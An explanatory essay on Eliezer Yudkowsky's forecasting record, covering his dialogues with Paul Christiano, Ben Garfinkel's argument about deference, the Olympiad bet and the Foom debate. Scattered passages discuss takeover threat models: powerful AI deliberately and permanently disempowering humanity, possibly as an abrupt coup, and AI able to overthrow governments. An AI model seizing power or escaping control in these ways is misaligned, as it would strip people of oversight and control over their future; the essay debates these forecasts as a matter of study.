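# Yudkowsky's forecasting record and whether to defer to him on AI risk

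## Who is arguing, and about what

Eliezer Yudkowsky is an American writer and researcher who did much to found the study of catastrophic risk from artificial intelligence. He believes that advanced AI will almost certainly kill everyone. Since 2021, researchers who know his work well have argued over how much others should rely on that belief. His critics say that he seldom makes forecasts anyone can check, that his record is mixed, and that people who cannot judge the arguments themselves should give his estimate of the risk no special weight. His defenders reply that he worked on the problem when few others took it seriously, and that such thinkers always make some bad guesses. Much of the argument is among people who agree that AI could end in catastrophe.

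### The people

Yudkowsky helped to found the organisation that became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). Its founders first meant to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do whatever a human mind can do, but later turned to alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what people want. By April 2024, MIRI had grown so pessimistic about solving alignment in time that it made public communication and policy change its top priority (MIRI, 2024). Yudkowsky's own position has not softened. *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025), a statement he co-wrote, predicts human extinction if anyone builds superintelligent AI with methods like today's. His 2025 book with his colleague Nate Soares is titled *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

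Paul Christiano heads the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit. He earlier led alignment work at OpenAI, where he invented reinforcement learning from human feedback, a way of training models on people's judgements of their answers. He takes the danger from AI seriously. In September 2026 he wrote of a meaningful risk of irreversible loss of control "in the very near term" (Christiano 2026, *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*). Two months later the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel reported Christiano's estimate of a one-in-three chance that, if nobody slows down, AI powerful enough to overthrow the government will exist within a year (Patel 2026, *Paul Christiano*).

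The researcher Ben Garfinkel had already published criticisms of the standard arguments for AI risk when he wrote *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* (2022). In it, he credits Yudkowsky and the philosopher Nick Bostrom with doing more than anyone else to develop and popularise the worry about AI. He also thinks that some people dismiss Yudkowsky too quickly for his lack of formal credentials.

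### From the 2021 dialogues to June 2022

Between September and November 2021, MIRI's researchers held chatroom conversations with people from other groups, and MIRI published the logs almost unedited. Yudkowsky started from the view that the field had made almost no progress on alignment, that he had no promising ideas left, and that success would require his model of the world to be wrong in some surprising way that helped humanity.

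Yudkowsky argued with Christiano mainly about takeoff, the transition from roughly human-level AI to AI far beyond humans. Christiano thought that the essential technology already existed, and that its effects would grow gradually and predictably as people scaled it up over the coming decades. Yudkowsky thought that nobody yet knew how to build AGI or could say when they would, and that once someone found out, it would be a short step to AI that could destroy the world. In their dialogue on takeoff speeds, they discussed a concrete test of these views. Christiano's version of slow takeoff requires the world economy to double over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Yudkowsky expected growth to stay at about 5 per cent a year until everyone suddenly died. They also looked for nearer-term predictions on which they disagreed enough to bet.

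On 1 April 2022 Yudkowsky posted an essay, now known as "Death with Dignity", under a title announcing it as MIRI's new strategy. He wrote that humanity would not solve alignment, or even try very hard, and that since survival was out of reach, people should aim to die with a little more dignity. He defined dignity as the logarithm of humanity's odds of survival, where odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it does not. On this scale, raising the chance of survival from one in a thousand to two in a thousand counts almost exactly as much as raising it from a half to two-thirds, because both steps double the odds. Work can therefore be worthwhile even if the chance of survival stays tiny. Much of the essay is practical advice based on this idea. Yudkowsky tells readers not to pretend that a hopeless scheme will work, lie to keep others calm, or break their ethical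 rules in desperation, because he thinks any lucky break will go to people who have stayed realistic.

The essay's date and style made it hard to interpret. At the end, an imagined questioner asks whether it is an April Fool's joke. Yudkowsky answers that of course it is, then tells the questioner to work out for himself which world he lives in. Some readers took the essay as a surrender and angrily refused to give up, while others said it had finally persuaded them to work on alignment. A colleague at MIRI then explained, with Yudkowsky's and Soares's approval, that only the title and that last answer were jokes. The colleague said the gloom was sincere, but phrases such as "0%" were used loosely and MIRI had not given up. Not everyone at MIRI shared Yudkowsky's near-certainty. In a survey about a year earlier, five MIRI researchers gave estimates of the chance of a bad outcome that ranged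 from 66 to 98 per cent.

Jeffrey Ladish, replying in *Don't die with dignity; instead play to your outs*, granted for the sake of argument that doom was very likely and that people should maximise the log odds of survival. He objected to the "die with dignity" mindset, which he found depressing and likely to reduce his effort. A later essay, *Success without dignity*, disputes the odds, arguing that things could still go many different ways and that luck might be enough.

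In May, Jotto999 (2022), a forecaster on Metaculus, complained in *Beware boasting about non-existent forecasting track records* that Yudkowsky took credit for a record he had never put into a form that anyone could score. Metaculus is a website that collects and scores probability forecasts. Sempere (2022) listed the post first among the month's highlights in *Forecasting Newsletter*.

In early June, *AGI Ruin* (Yudkowsky, 2022) gave the arguments that "Death with Dignity" had mostly left out, in a long list of reasons why alignment is lethally hard. Yudkowsky stressed that his standard for success was low, and that he would accept a powerful AGI with less than a fifty per cent chance of killing more than a billion people. He also thought the problem was soluble in principle, and that people with a textbook from a hundred years in the future could build a safe superintelligence in about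 six months. But he argued that they have no such textbook, and that the first failure with a sufficiently dangerous system would leave nobody alive to try again.

Christiano and Garfinkel each published a reply to Yudkowsky on 19 June 2022. Christiano (2022) answered *AGI Ruin* in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, listing 19 points of agreement and 27 of disagreement. He accepts that powerful AI has a good chance of deliberately and permanently disempowering humanity, that this could look like an abrupt coup, and that someone who thinks the situation hopeless should still work to raise the log odds of survival. Garfinkel, who had written most of his post in response to "Death with Dignity", set aside most of the technical argument and asked how much Yudkowsky's opinion should count.

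### Why Garfinkel thought deference mattered

Deference means moving one's beliefs or actions towards another person's because that person holds them, beyond what their arguments alone would justify. Garfinkel accepts deference in general, since someone new to a subject does well to notice what people who have spent years on it believe. He objects to the special weight that many gave to Yudkowsky's views. He argues only that, on the size of the risk, people should defer to Yudkowsky no more than to anyone else who is smart and has thought about AI risk for a long time.

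Garfinkel feared three kinds of harm from an excessive belief in doom. The most direct is that it would distort people's priorities, including where they put their money and careers. Someone who puts the chance of death by AI at 99 per cent will expect work against pandemics to affect humanity's survival in only one possible future out of a hundred, while someone who puts it at 5 per cent will think that work could matter in ninety-five. He also worried about morale, since people who expect to die soon grow anxious and alienated, and about reputation, since a community that looks irrational, cultish or threatening will struggle to recruit and keep the people it needs. Even so, he thought it would be dishonest and corrosive for people to hide their real level of concern.

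Garfinkel worried most about newcomers, who tend to copy well-known figures and often do not know how widely opinion varies among researchers. Their deference can also make one opinion look like several. If one person adopts Yudkowsky's estimate and a second adopts it from the first, a third hears what sound like two independent opinions. Garfinkel took the reaction to "Death with Dignity" as a sign of deference, because the essay contained little new argument and he could not imagine it having nearly as much effect if someone else had written it. This evidence is suggestive at best, because Yudkowsky had been making his case for years, and some of those who reacted may already have found it persuasive and needed only a reminder.

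Garfinkel estimated the existential risk from misaligned AI this century at a low to middle single-digit percentage, "with a lot of volatility". Existential risk here means the risk of human extinction or an equally permanent ruin. He called even that figure extremely high, and he did not claim that his own record was better than Yudkowsky's. He also acknowledged that Yudkowsky does not ask anyone to defer to him, has explained his reasoning at great length so that people can judge it, and has often warned against relying too heavily on others' opinions.

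### Three questions that run together

Participants argue about whether Yudkowsky's arguments are good, whether his credences are calibrated, and how much weight a non-expert should give his opinion. They move between these questions, often within a paragraph, and evidence about one may have little bearing on the others.

Whether the arguments are good depends on how AI systems learn and what they will be able to do, which is what most of Christiano's 27 disagreements are about. Neither a wrong guess Yudkowsky made at twenty nor a run of lucky predictions would change whether the arguments are sound.

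A credence is the probability a person gives to a claim. Calibration is how closely someone's stated credences match how often such claims prove true. About 80 per cent of the things a well-calibrated person calls 80 per cent likely happen. An overconfident person's credences are too close to 0 or 100. Someone can reason well about what might go wrong and still be overconfident about whether it will, which is roughly Christiano's view of Yudkowsky. He thinks *AGI Ruin* contains many good considerations but makes assertions much stronger than those considerations support. Someone can also be well calibrated without being informative. In a town where it rains on three days in ten, a man who says "30 per cent" every morning without looking out of the window is perfectly calibrated, but his forecasts don't help anyone tell which days will be wet.

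How much weight a non-expert should give Yudkowsky's views depends partly on how good his arguments are and how well calibrated he is. It also depends on who else the non-expert can consult, how much they can check themselves, and what they have to decide. His probability estimate for AI catastrophe matters much more to a funder dividing a budget between AI and pandemics than to a student looking for important ideas to read about.

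How much weight a forecast deserves also depends on whether it is an inside view or an all-things-considered view. An inside view is what someone concludes from their own model of a subject, before allowing for other people's disagreement. An all-things-considered view gives those other people some weight. Suppose a meteorologist's own model gives an 80 per cent chance of rain, but she settles on 55 after learning that four colleagues with the same data say 40. If she announces 55, a listener who averages it with her colleagues' figures counts the colleagues twice. Yudkowsky's views on AI rest mainly on his own models, and in "Death with Dignity" he was sarcastic about readers who feel obliged to take a weighted average of everyone's opinions. His near-certainty therefore looks like an inside view, though he shows little sign that he would lower it much to account for the people who disagree.

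### How to compare two forecasters

Suppose that Anna and Boris forecast rain for the same town. On Monday Anna says 80 per cent and Boris says 40. If it rains, Anna gave what happened twice the probability that Boris gave it, and she gains one bit of credit on him. If the day stays dry, Anna had given that outcome 20 per cent and Boris 60, three times as much, so Boris gains about 1.6 bits. For any single event, Anna's credit over Boris is

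log₂ (Anna's probability for what happened ÷ Boris's probability for what happened)

and the credits add up from one day to the next. If both repeat Monday's figures for ten days and it rains on seven of them, Anna gains seven bits on the wet days, loses about 4.8 on the dry ones, and finishes roughly 2.2 bits ahead. One wet day fewer would put her slightly behind.

This method heavily penalises extreme forecasts that turn out wrong. If Anna had given a 99 per cent chance of rain every morning, the same seven wet days and three dry ones would have left her more than eight bits behind Boris, even though she leaned the right way on seven days and he did on only three. When both say 80 per cent, they stay level whatever the weather does, so two people who expect the same things of the next few years cannot gain on each other until their forecasts differ.

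Another forecaster, Clara, says only that rain is "likely". That could mean 55 per cent or 95 per cent, which would give a dry day a probability of 45 or 5 per cent. If the day is dry, her scores under those two readings differ by more than three bits, and nothing she said settles which reading is right. She could name a figure in the evening, but by then she would know whether it had rained. Clara may be the best forecaster in town, but the method can't score her because she gave no number to put into the formula.

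## Has Yudkowsky made forecasts that can be checked?

Yudkowsky has often said that events have matched his views. When he and Christiano talked in September 2021, Christiano complained that Yudkowsky seldom said beforehand what he expected, so nobody could check this. Earlier that day, Yudkowsky had gone through Christiano's 2018 essay on takeoff speeds passage by passage. He concluded that it would persuade the sort of people who had been caught unprepared by AlphaGo (which beat a champion at the board game Go in 2016), GPT-3 (a 2020 language model) and AlphaFold 2 (which predicts the shapes of proteins). Christiano replied that Yudkowsky could say this only if his own view had predicted something different, and asked what it predicted next.

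Yudkowsky thought that the years from 2015 to 2020 had gone even further in his direction, and away from that of the economist Robin Hanson, his opponent in the 2008 Foom debate, than he had expected. He counted the difference as his own error. Christiano thought that any predictions drawn from Yudkowsky's views for those years were more wrong than right. Neither had written down odds, so neither could show that he was right.

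### The bets they could not agree on

Christiano's slow takeoff requires world output to double in four years, which means growth of about 19 per cent a year, against 3 or 4 per cent in recent decades. Yudkowsky was happy to argue that this would never happen, but he could only win a bet on it if the world ended first. In *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, Christiano (2022) later gave a 25 per cent chance to a milder version, in which automation causes growth above 10 per cent a year for four consecutive years before 2045. Yudkowsky would win once the end of the world looked too close for four such years to happen first. Christiano admitted that this was unsatisfying, since Yudkowsky could hardly win before 2045 in any other way.

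Attempts to bet on nearer events failed because Yudkowsky's view allowed for almost anything. Christiano expected income from Codex, OpenAI's code-writing model, to start below $10 million a year and double each year. Yudkowsky said he would have no right to be surprised if Codex stagnated for five years, or if programmers everywhere adopted it within two. Ajeya Cotra, an AI forecaster who had joined the conversation, suggested betting on how many of a set of benchmarks would depart from their trends as models grew. Yudkowsky doubted that this would work either, because he too expected most measurable trends to hold for the next step. He thought that if he named a trend that suited his view, Christiano would bet on it too.

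Christiano made one forecast that anyone can look up. He said the chipmaker Nvidia could not keep its large markup on AI chips, and that its shares would do worse than those of other companies exposed to AI. He set no end date, but the AI boom later made Nvidia the world's most valuable company. This does not improve Yudkowsky's record, because he had offered no forecast of his own.

Yudkowsky listed outcomes he thought more likely on Christiano's view than on his own. Besides the four-year doubling, he named ordinary programmers earning $10 million a year and $10 trillion spent on training a single model. Christiano did not expect many ordinary programmers to earn that much, and expected a $10 trillion model only after humanity had faced the danger from AI. The two also looked for claims that Yudkowsky thought very unlikely, so that he could make the surprising prediction. *IMO challenge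 bet with Eliezer* reports that they found no clean disagreement that would resolve "before the end of days".

### Knowing the endpoint without knowing the path

Yudkowsky answered that the end of a process can be easier to predict than the path to it. One of his examples was a nuclear reactor. If each neutron in a pile of uranium leads on average to 0.999 new ones, the reaction dies out, but at 1.001 it grows until something stops it. Someone who understands this can be confident about what happens above the threshold without knowing when anyone will build a large enough pile or how useful smaller piles will be. Yudkowsky's confident claims are about AI far above the human level. He compared the period before that to atmospheric turbulence, which has less effect on anything that climbs high enough.

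He also expected economic growth to stay near its usual rate until AI was powerful enough to get around governments altogether, because he thought regulation and bureaucracy already stop most clever ideas from raising output. People can design a vaccine in a day, for example, and then wait years for permission to sell it. He thought it was up to Christiano to make forecasts, because someone who believes the future is orderly can publish bold predictions for the next five years and earn a reputation from them without needing an opponent.

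The argument is sound up to a point, since two people can agree about the next few years but disagree about what follows, and one of them may be right. Christiano accepted that his disagreement with Yudkowsky might be like this, but said that Yudkowsky should not then claim that his worldview had been making great predictions. If both views implied the same predictions for the past decade, its events cannot favour one view over the other.

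Some evidence against Yudkowsky could appear before the catastrophe he predicts. He said that even a single year of 10 per cent growth, if AI had clearly caused it, would sound like the beginning of Christiano's story. A long period in which AI did most AI research under human control would also count against him. Christiano expected AI to double the speed of research, then double it again within perhaps six months, and again within three. Yudkowsky's first reaction was that AI doing all the research sounded like something that would happen after the end of the world, but he did not want to commit himself before he understood what Christiano meant.

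Christiano also predicted that investment in AI would reach trillions of dollars before the critical point. Yudkowsky said this sounded like something his model more or less ruled out, but he softened this the next day. He could imagine the path to AGI running through an investment boom, though the history of technology made him doubt it, and he thought everybody would still die. So a gradual, expensive takeoff would be strong evidence against his account of how AI develops, but much weaker evidence against his belief that it ends in extinction.

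Humanity's survival is weak evidence about who forecast better. If one person gives a 30 per cent chance that AI kills everyone by 2030 and another gives 3 per cent, survival to 2030 favours the second by less than half a bit of evidence. Yudkowsky has mostly declined to attach probabilities to dates, so his critics can't do this calculation for him. The closest thing is a $100 bet at even odds with the economist Bryan Caplan, which Yudkowsky loses if the world still exists on 1 January 2030. But money is worth little to someone who expects to be dead, and a commenter on *Beware boasting about non-existent forecasting track records* who had looked into such bets concluded that you can't infer anything about the bettors' confidence from the odds.

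### The Olympiad bet

The dialogues did produce one bet, on the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), a contest in which school students attempt six hard problems over two days. In November 2021 forecasters on Metaculus gave AI about an 8 per cent chance of winning gold by 2025, under the rules of a challenge set up for the purpose. Yudkowsky thought this too low and doubled it. Christiano at first thought 2025 was out of reach, but he looked up past problems and medal thresholds and within a week settled on 8 per cent.

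*IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* set down the terms in February 2022. An AI built before the contest had to be capable of gold, within the contest's time limits, in one of the years from 2022 to 2025. Yudkowsky had said "at least 16%", and after emailing him Christiano treated this as 16 per cent exactly. The possible gains were

- for Yudkowsky, if an AI won gold: log₂(0.16 ÷ 0.08) = 1 bit
- for Christiano, if none did: log₂(0.92 ÷ 0.84) ≈ 0.13 bits

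Christiano stood to gain less because both men thought gold was unlikely. Christiano also gave a 4 per cent chance that an AI would solve the hardest problem in one of those years. Yudkowsky gave no probability for that.

In July 2025 Google DeepMind and OpenAI each announced a score of 35 out of 42 on the International Mathematical Olympiad, exactly the gold threshold. *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold* (2025) collects the laboratories' statements. Both systems were language models that wrote their proofs in ordinary prose. They solved the first five problems and failed on the sixth. The Olympiad's graders marked Google's answers. OpenAI ran its model separately, in two sessions of four and a half hours without tools or internet access, and had three former medallists mark each proof.

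In a comment on *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*, a page on the prediction market Manifold, Christiano had promised to concede after any credible announcement that an AI had fully solved enough of the 2025 problems for gold. A commenter on the original bet later reported that the market had resolved to yes, "with Paul confirming". The hardest problem remained unsolved, as Christiano had expected.

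Yudkowsky therefore won his one bit. A reader who had trusted the two men equally and had no other evidence would now give Yudkowsky two-thirds of the weight and Christiano one-third. Someone who confidently and correctly calls a single coin toss gains the same advantage over someone who said fifty-fifty. It would take seven such results in a row to reach odds of a hundred to one in his favor.

Several considerations support a smaller update than that. Neither man had studied the question for long, and Yudkowsky got his number by doubling someone else's. He too had thought AI was much more likely to fail than to succeed. Christiano had described the bet as a test of his intuition about a field he had never worked in. There was hardly any trend to extrapolate, and few people had invested in automated theorem proving, so the result could provide little evidence about whether progress is smooth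 in areas where many people compete. One commenter thought most deep learning researchers would have given a probability above 16 per cent, which would make Yudkowsky's side of the bet the conventional one. Another would have raised Yudkowsky's relative weight by only about 5 per cent.

The 2025 problems also happened to favor the AI systems. Epoch AI's *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* (2025) compared the problems using difficulty ratings by Evan Chen, a coach of the American team. The Olympiad usually has two hard problems, but in 2025 it had one. The AI systems solved the other five, which were rated between 5 and 25, no harder than problems AI had solved before. The hard problem was rated 50, a level only two others had reached since 2000. The same systems might have missed gold if a second hard problem had replaced a medium one. Epoch AI thought the main advance was in reliability,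 since the models had produced five complete proofs with a single submission for each.

Christiano said in 2022 that an AI winning gold would raise his probability of transformative AI by 2040 from 25 to perhaps 40 per cent, and his probability of an abrupt takeoff from 30 to perhaps 50 per cent. He said he would move somewhat less if the hardest problems remained unsolved, as they did. Shortly before the 2025 result, he wrote that public AI progress in mathematics had been near the 90th percentile of what he had expected. These are substantial shifts towards Yudkowsky's views on AI, though the bet itself is weak evidence of which of the two forecasts better.

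### The quarrel over "track record"

Jotto999's complaint in May 2022 went beyond the dialogues with Christiano. *Beware boasting about non-existent forecasting track records* compares Yudkowsky to a financial pundit who always warns of a recession, says nobody can know when it will come, and takes credit whenever the market falls. Jotto999 argues that to earn a track record, forecasters must write their forecasts down beforehand, attach probabilities, use terms clear enough for people to agree on what happened, and make enough forecasts to rule out luck.

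Two remarks Yudkowsky made that spring about Metaculus prompted the post. After the site's forecasters moved their estimated date for a weak form of AGI much earlier, Yudkowsky wrote that being a slightly better reasoner means watching others "slowly update in excruciatingly predictable directions". His point was that if anyone can tell which way a forecast will move, the forecasters should have moved it already. The estimated date moved earlier again after DeepMind released Gato, a single system that could hold a conversation, play video games and control a robot arm. Yudkowsky said that Gato had not changed his own view. Jotto999 objected that Yudkowsky had never entered a forecast on the question himself, so nobody could compare his accuracy with that of the people he was mocking.

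One of those people, David Johnston, explained in the comments that he had doubted anyone would bother to combine language and game-playing in one system, as the question required. After Gato did that, Johnston moved his estimate from 2034 to 2026. He was partly correcting a guess about what researchers would choose to build, not just noticing late that AI was improving. The forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo sided with Yudkowsky on this point, because Gato combined components that others had published years before.

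Yudkowsky replied in the same thread that his April remark, which asked what the Metaculus forecast would look like in three years, had implicitly predicted that the timeline would shorten again within that period. A month later it shortened by about the same amount. He called this "a successful advance prediction, if something of a meta one", and rebuked Jotto999 for leaving it out. He also admitted that he had again understated his position.

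The commenter Eli Tyre answered that if the estimate hadn't changed, Yudkowsky could have said he was only asking a question, and most people would have forgotten it. Another commenter, artifex, pointed out that a five-year shortening at some point in three years was unremarkable for such a volatile forecast, and that most Metaculus users would have predicted one too. The estimate for general AI later went from 2036 in July 2022 to 2043 in September, then back to 2038, which is hard to reconcile with the excruciating predictability Yudkowsky described. The Olympiad forecasts fit his description better. According to figures quoted in *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold*, the median forecast for an AI gold medal was 2043 in July 2021, then 2029, 2028 and 2026 in the three following Julys. But Jotto999's rules are meant to prevent people from picking out a question like this afterwards.

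Jotto999 had written that Yudkowsky "claimed" a great forecasting record, but Kokotajlo objected that he could find no such claim in the quotations. Yudkowsky thought that he reasoned better than most Metaculus users, which is different from having a record to prove it. Jotto999 accepted the point and changed "claimed" to "implied". Others in the thread looked for his actual record. A public registry of bets listed two losses and no wins for Yudkowsky, although in one of the losses he had staked 1 against his opponent's 20. He had also bought shares on 23 March 2020, the day the market hit its low for the year. Four or five items of this kind are too few to measure anyone's calibration.

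Rob Bensinger, a colleague of Yudkowsky's at MIRI, thought Jotto999 was asking for too much. Yudkowsky had said that Metaculus was wrong about one very difficult question, and Bensinger argued that a physicist could say the same about a forecast involving physics without first beating Metaculus on hundreds of other questions. Bensinger also thought that, in the 2021 dialogues, Christiano claimed to be unusually good at this sort of prediction without having shown Yudkowsky a long list of successes, whereas Yudkowsky claimed no special skill at timing narrow advances in AI. Christiano called this account unreasonable, replying that Yudkowsky had said many times that he predicted better than other people and had used this as a reason to dismiss their arguments.

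Christiano has the stronger argument in this exchange. Bensinger is right that a person can disagree with one forecast without having a long record. But Yudkowsky went further and told readers that people who reasoned like Christiano had been unprepared for AlphaGo and GPT-3. That is a claim about who predicts better, and it needs the kind of evidence Jotto999 asked for.

Yudkowsky avoids naming years because he considers it "a cognitively harmful sort of activity", fears that any probabilities he stated would be worse than the intuitions behind them, and worries about the effect on other people's mental health. One of his defenders added that a safety researcher has nothing to gain from publishing dates, because if they are right everyone is dead, and if they are wrong opponents will use them to call the researcher a crank. Jotto999 replied that people get better at stating probabilities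 with practice, as the psychologist Philip Tetlock found in his studies of forecasters, and that someone who keeps telling readers they are doomed is not protecting their mental health. A forecaster who is very unsure can also give a very wide range of dates.

Given the argument about endpoints, questions about the next three years may not test Yudkowsky's theory of AI, but his answers would still show how well calibrated he is.

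### The dispute over biological anchors

Yudkowsky came closest to giving a date in December 2021, in an essay attacking a forecast by Cotra. Her method, known as biological anchors, uses biological quantities, such as the computation done by a human brain, to estimate how much computing power it would take to train a transformative AI, then projects when someone could afford that much. Her median was near 2050. Yudkowsky argued that an AI would use computing power so differently from a brain that we can learn almost nothing from the comparison, and he called the method "the trick that never works". He gave no estimate of his own, but acknowledged that his behaviour seemed to reveal a median "well before 2050".

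In the thread under Jotto999's post, Christiano pointed out that "never works" is a claim about track records, since it implies that the method has done worse than whatever Yudkowsky does instead. Kokotajlo, who had defended Yudkowsky over Gato, thought the people who had used biological anchors in the past had done remarkably well, and much better than Yudkowsky. Bensinger thought Yudkowsky still deserved some credit, because the Metaculus estimate had since moved from 2052 to 2035. But he called this a very small update, given that Yudkowsky had never published a full set of probabilities.

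By late 2026 a median of 2050 looks too late. *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold* reported in July 2025 that many people already gave a 40 per cent chance to dates as early as 2029, and Christiano's own estimates for the near future are now far more alarming than they were in 2021. Yudkowsky was probably right about the direction of the error, but he can gain little credit for it. Someone with a median of 2050 already gives a 50 per cent chance to an earlier date, so even a rival who was certain of an earlier date would outscore them by only one bit. To gain more, Yudkowsky would have had to say which years he thought likely, and "well before 2050" fits both 2027 and 2040. The change in forecasts since 2021 is also little evidence about whether his reason for rejecting the method was right, because a comparison with the brain could be a sensible way to estimate and still give a date twenty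 years too late.

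## Garfinkel's six examples and the replies to them

Garfinkel supported his case with six examples from Yudkowsky's career, beginning with an essay that Yudkowsky finished at about twenty. The two oldest forecasts have failed. Whether the others count as errors depends partly on what the reader already believes about AI.

### Nanotechnology by 2010

In an essay he last revised in 1999, Yudkowsky predicted that nanotechnology that could build things atom by atom would arrive suddenly and soon. He believed Eric Drexler, the engineer who popularised the idea, was suggesting about 2013, and his own guess was "no later than 2010". Laboratories could already make any DNA sequence and move single atoms. Yudkowsky thought the technology would be powerful enough to destroy the planet and that somebody would almost certainly misuse it, so he wanted superintelligence to arrive first. Garfinkel writes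 in *On Deference and Yudkowsky’s AI Risk Estimates* that, as he understands it, this concern was a large part of the reason for founding MIRI.

Oliver Habryka, who runs the discussion site LessWrong, replied in the comments that this was like attacking someone's school essay on communism. He listed some of his own teenage beliefs, including that any given nuclear power plant was quite likely to explode within a year. He also pointed out that Yudkowsky tells readers on his website to treat anything from 2001 or earlier as the work of a different person with the same name. Another commenter answered that disavowing a bad forecast does not remove it from a person's record. Habryka thought the disavowal still mattered because someone who has visibly learned from a mistake is less likely to repeat it.

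Garfinkel had mentioned Yudkowsky's age in the post, but thought the forecast still counted because it closely resembled the present one. Yudkowsky again expects a new technology to kill everyone soon, and again puts the probability far higher than most people do. He was also more committed to the forecast than a teenager who worries about nuclear power, who has usually picked up the worry from other people and doesn't found an organisation to deal with it. Garfinkel is right that the example is relevant, but it is a single forecast from more than 25 years ago, so it can justify only some extra suspicion of Yudkowsky's later alarms.

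Survival can count as evidence against a forecast of doom, though one might object that nobody would be around to see such a forecast come true. Suppose one person says that a bomb in the cellar will almost certainly go off at noon, and another says it is probably a dud. If everyone in the building is alive at one o'clock, they have good reason to think the second person was right, even though an explosion would have killed them. Half of the nanotechnology forecast can be checked without this argument, because Yudkowsky said the technology would exist by 2010 and it did not.

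### AGI from his own team

In 2001 Yudkowsky's institute expected its "final-stage AI" to surpass humans between 2005 and 2020, "probably around 2008 or 2010". It also announced Flare, a programming language for building self-improving AI. According to its documentation, Flare would solve problems that no other language realistically could. By about 2005 Yudkowsky was telling potential recruits that his latest theory of AI might allow a very small team to succeed if its members were brilliant.

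Garfinkel concluded that Yudkowsky had already been wrong once about AI arriving soon and had overrated his own insights into how to build it. He admitted that he had only skimmed some of the technical papers and had not read others. He judged them mainly by whether anyone had since built anything promising on them, and as far as he knew, nobody had.

Habryka pointed to the next sentence of the 2001 forecast, where Yudkowsky called the dates "only a guess" that depended heavily on funding. Habryka read the range as roughly a 70 per cent interval, and did not think 2020 had been an absurd date to give in 2000. The pseudonymous writer Gwern, who had followed Yudkowsky's work since about 2003, remembered thinking Flare ludicrous, but said that almost no effort had gone into it. He defended the theoretical papers by saying that Yudkowsky had never claimed other approaches to AI would fail, only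 that they would be extremely dangerous when they worked. Garfinkel replied that the theory was supposed to let a small group build AGI, and that there was no sign it had started a slower route to AGI.

Kokotajlo thought the early dates were to Yudkowsky's credit. In 1999 Yudkowsky had called 2020 the most realistic estimate for when a self-improving AI would surpass humans. Kokotajlo guessed that someone with that median would have given about 15 per cent to the years from 2025 to 2030, when he himself thought it most likely to happen. Almost everyone else in 1999 would have said zero, and the more thoughtful people perhaps 1 per cent. If AGI arrives in those years, a forecast of 15 per cent would score nearly four bits better than one of 1 per cent, a much larger gain than Yudkowsky made on the Olympiad.

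But the 15 per cent is Kokotajlo's reconstruction, and Yudkowsky never published it. Two years after guessing 2020, Yudkowsky also changed his best guess to a date about ten years earlier, which was the wrong direction. On Habryka's reading, the 2001 range left at most 30 per cent for all the years after 2020 combined. That may still be more than most of Yudkowsky's contemporaries would have given AGI by 2030, so a weaker form of Kokotajlo's point holds. It doesn't answer Garfinkel's other complaint, because foreseeing that somebody would build AGI within a few decades is different from being able to build it oneself.

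### The Foom debate

Yudkowsky and Hanson argued about how AI would develop on a shared blog in 2008, debated it live in 2011, and kept writing about it until 2013. Yudkowsky expected that an AI would begin to improve itself and within weeks or even hours become far more intelligent than anything else on Earth, which he called going "foom". He imagined a small team finding a few deep insights and using them, in a basement, to write a program clever enough to rewrite its own code. Hanson expected AI to speed up growth across the whole economy, with many firms trading and copying improvements, so that no single project could leave the rest behind.

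Garfinkel thought that such an extreme prediction needed very strong arguments, and that Yudkowsky's were weak. Yudkowsky had noted that the human genome fits into less than a gigabyte and that the brain looks simple compared with a computer operating system. He had also argued that a small change in brain design separates humans from chimpanzees, and that natural selection, a very simple process, had produced the human mind. Garfinkel accepted that a fairly short program might match a human being, but replied that it could still need enormous computing power to learn anything, in which case a clever team in a basement would fail.

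Garfinkel made Yudkowsky's prediction sound a little more extreme than it was. He wrote that Yudkowsky had thought it at least plausible that economic output could grow by twenty orders of magnitude in not much more than a week. The figure came from Hanson, and Yudkowsky had replied that it "doesn't sound right" except for the very end of the process, after the AI had nanotechnology. Before that, he expected some years of work to reach a critical point, then a gain of two to six orders of magnitude. Garfinkel gave the full quotation in a footnote and argued that the forecast was extreme under any interpretation.

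In 2023 *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* compared the debate's predictions with later events and assessed, for each prediction, whether Yudkowsky's or Hanson's readers would have been more surprised. The table combines its findings with points other people have raised.

| Question | Yudkowsky | Hanson | Closer so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Are the methods general? | One design able to learn many jobs | Many specialised tools and small improvements | Yudkowsky |
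| Will hand-coded knowledge work? | No | Promising | Yudkowsky |
| How much does computing power matter? | Much less than algorithms | A great deal | Hanson |
| Does AI need human knowledge? | Little, with the right design | A great deal | Hanson, with exceptions |
| Who builds it? | Possibly a small team | A large industry | Hanson |
| How abrupt is the takeoff? | Weeks or hours | Faster growth everywhere | Open |
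| When? | Unknown decade, probably this century | About 300 years, by one of his methods | Yudkowsky |

Yudkowsky's clearest win concerns CYC, a project to give a computer common sense by typing in millions of facts as logical statements. Hanson admired its "truly spectacular size, scope, and integration", but Yudkowsky said it knew nothing about the real world. In a comment on *Beware boasting about non-existent forecasting track records*, Zack Davis recalled Hanson's prediction that AI able to use CYC would come well before AI able to use ordinary human writing. Language models learned from ordinary writing, without CYC.

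On generality, Yudkowsky deserves credit, though less than he has claimed. He later recalled telling Hanson that people design cars without having a special part of the brain for it, and he saw GPT-3 as proof that general designs work even better than he had argued. *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* reports that a search of the debate's text did not find this argument. Yudkowsky did say that an AI able to replace a human in one demanding job could learn many others. That prediction concerns what AI could do and leaves open how simple its design would be.

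Gwern made the broadest case for Yudkowsky. He was amazed that anyone could see the last decade of AI as a victory for Hanson, who he said had expected experts to build a separate small model for each problem. Gwern argued that a few dozen lines of code now describe a general design that takes over one field after another, and that small changes to those lines can greatly change what the system can do. Garfinkel agreed that Hanson had been wrong about CYC and too keen on separate modules, but still thought Hanson had been more accurate about computing power and data.

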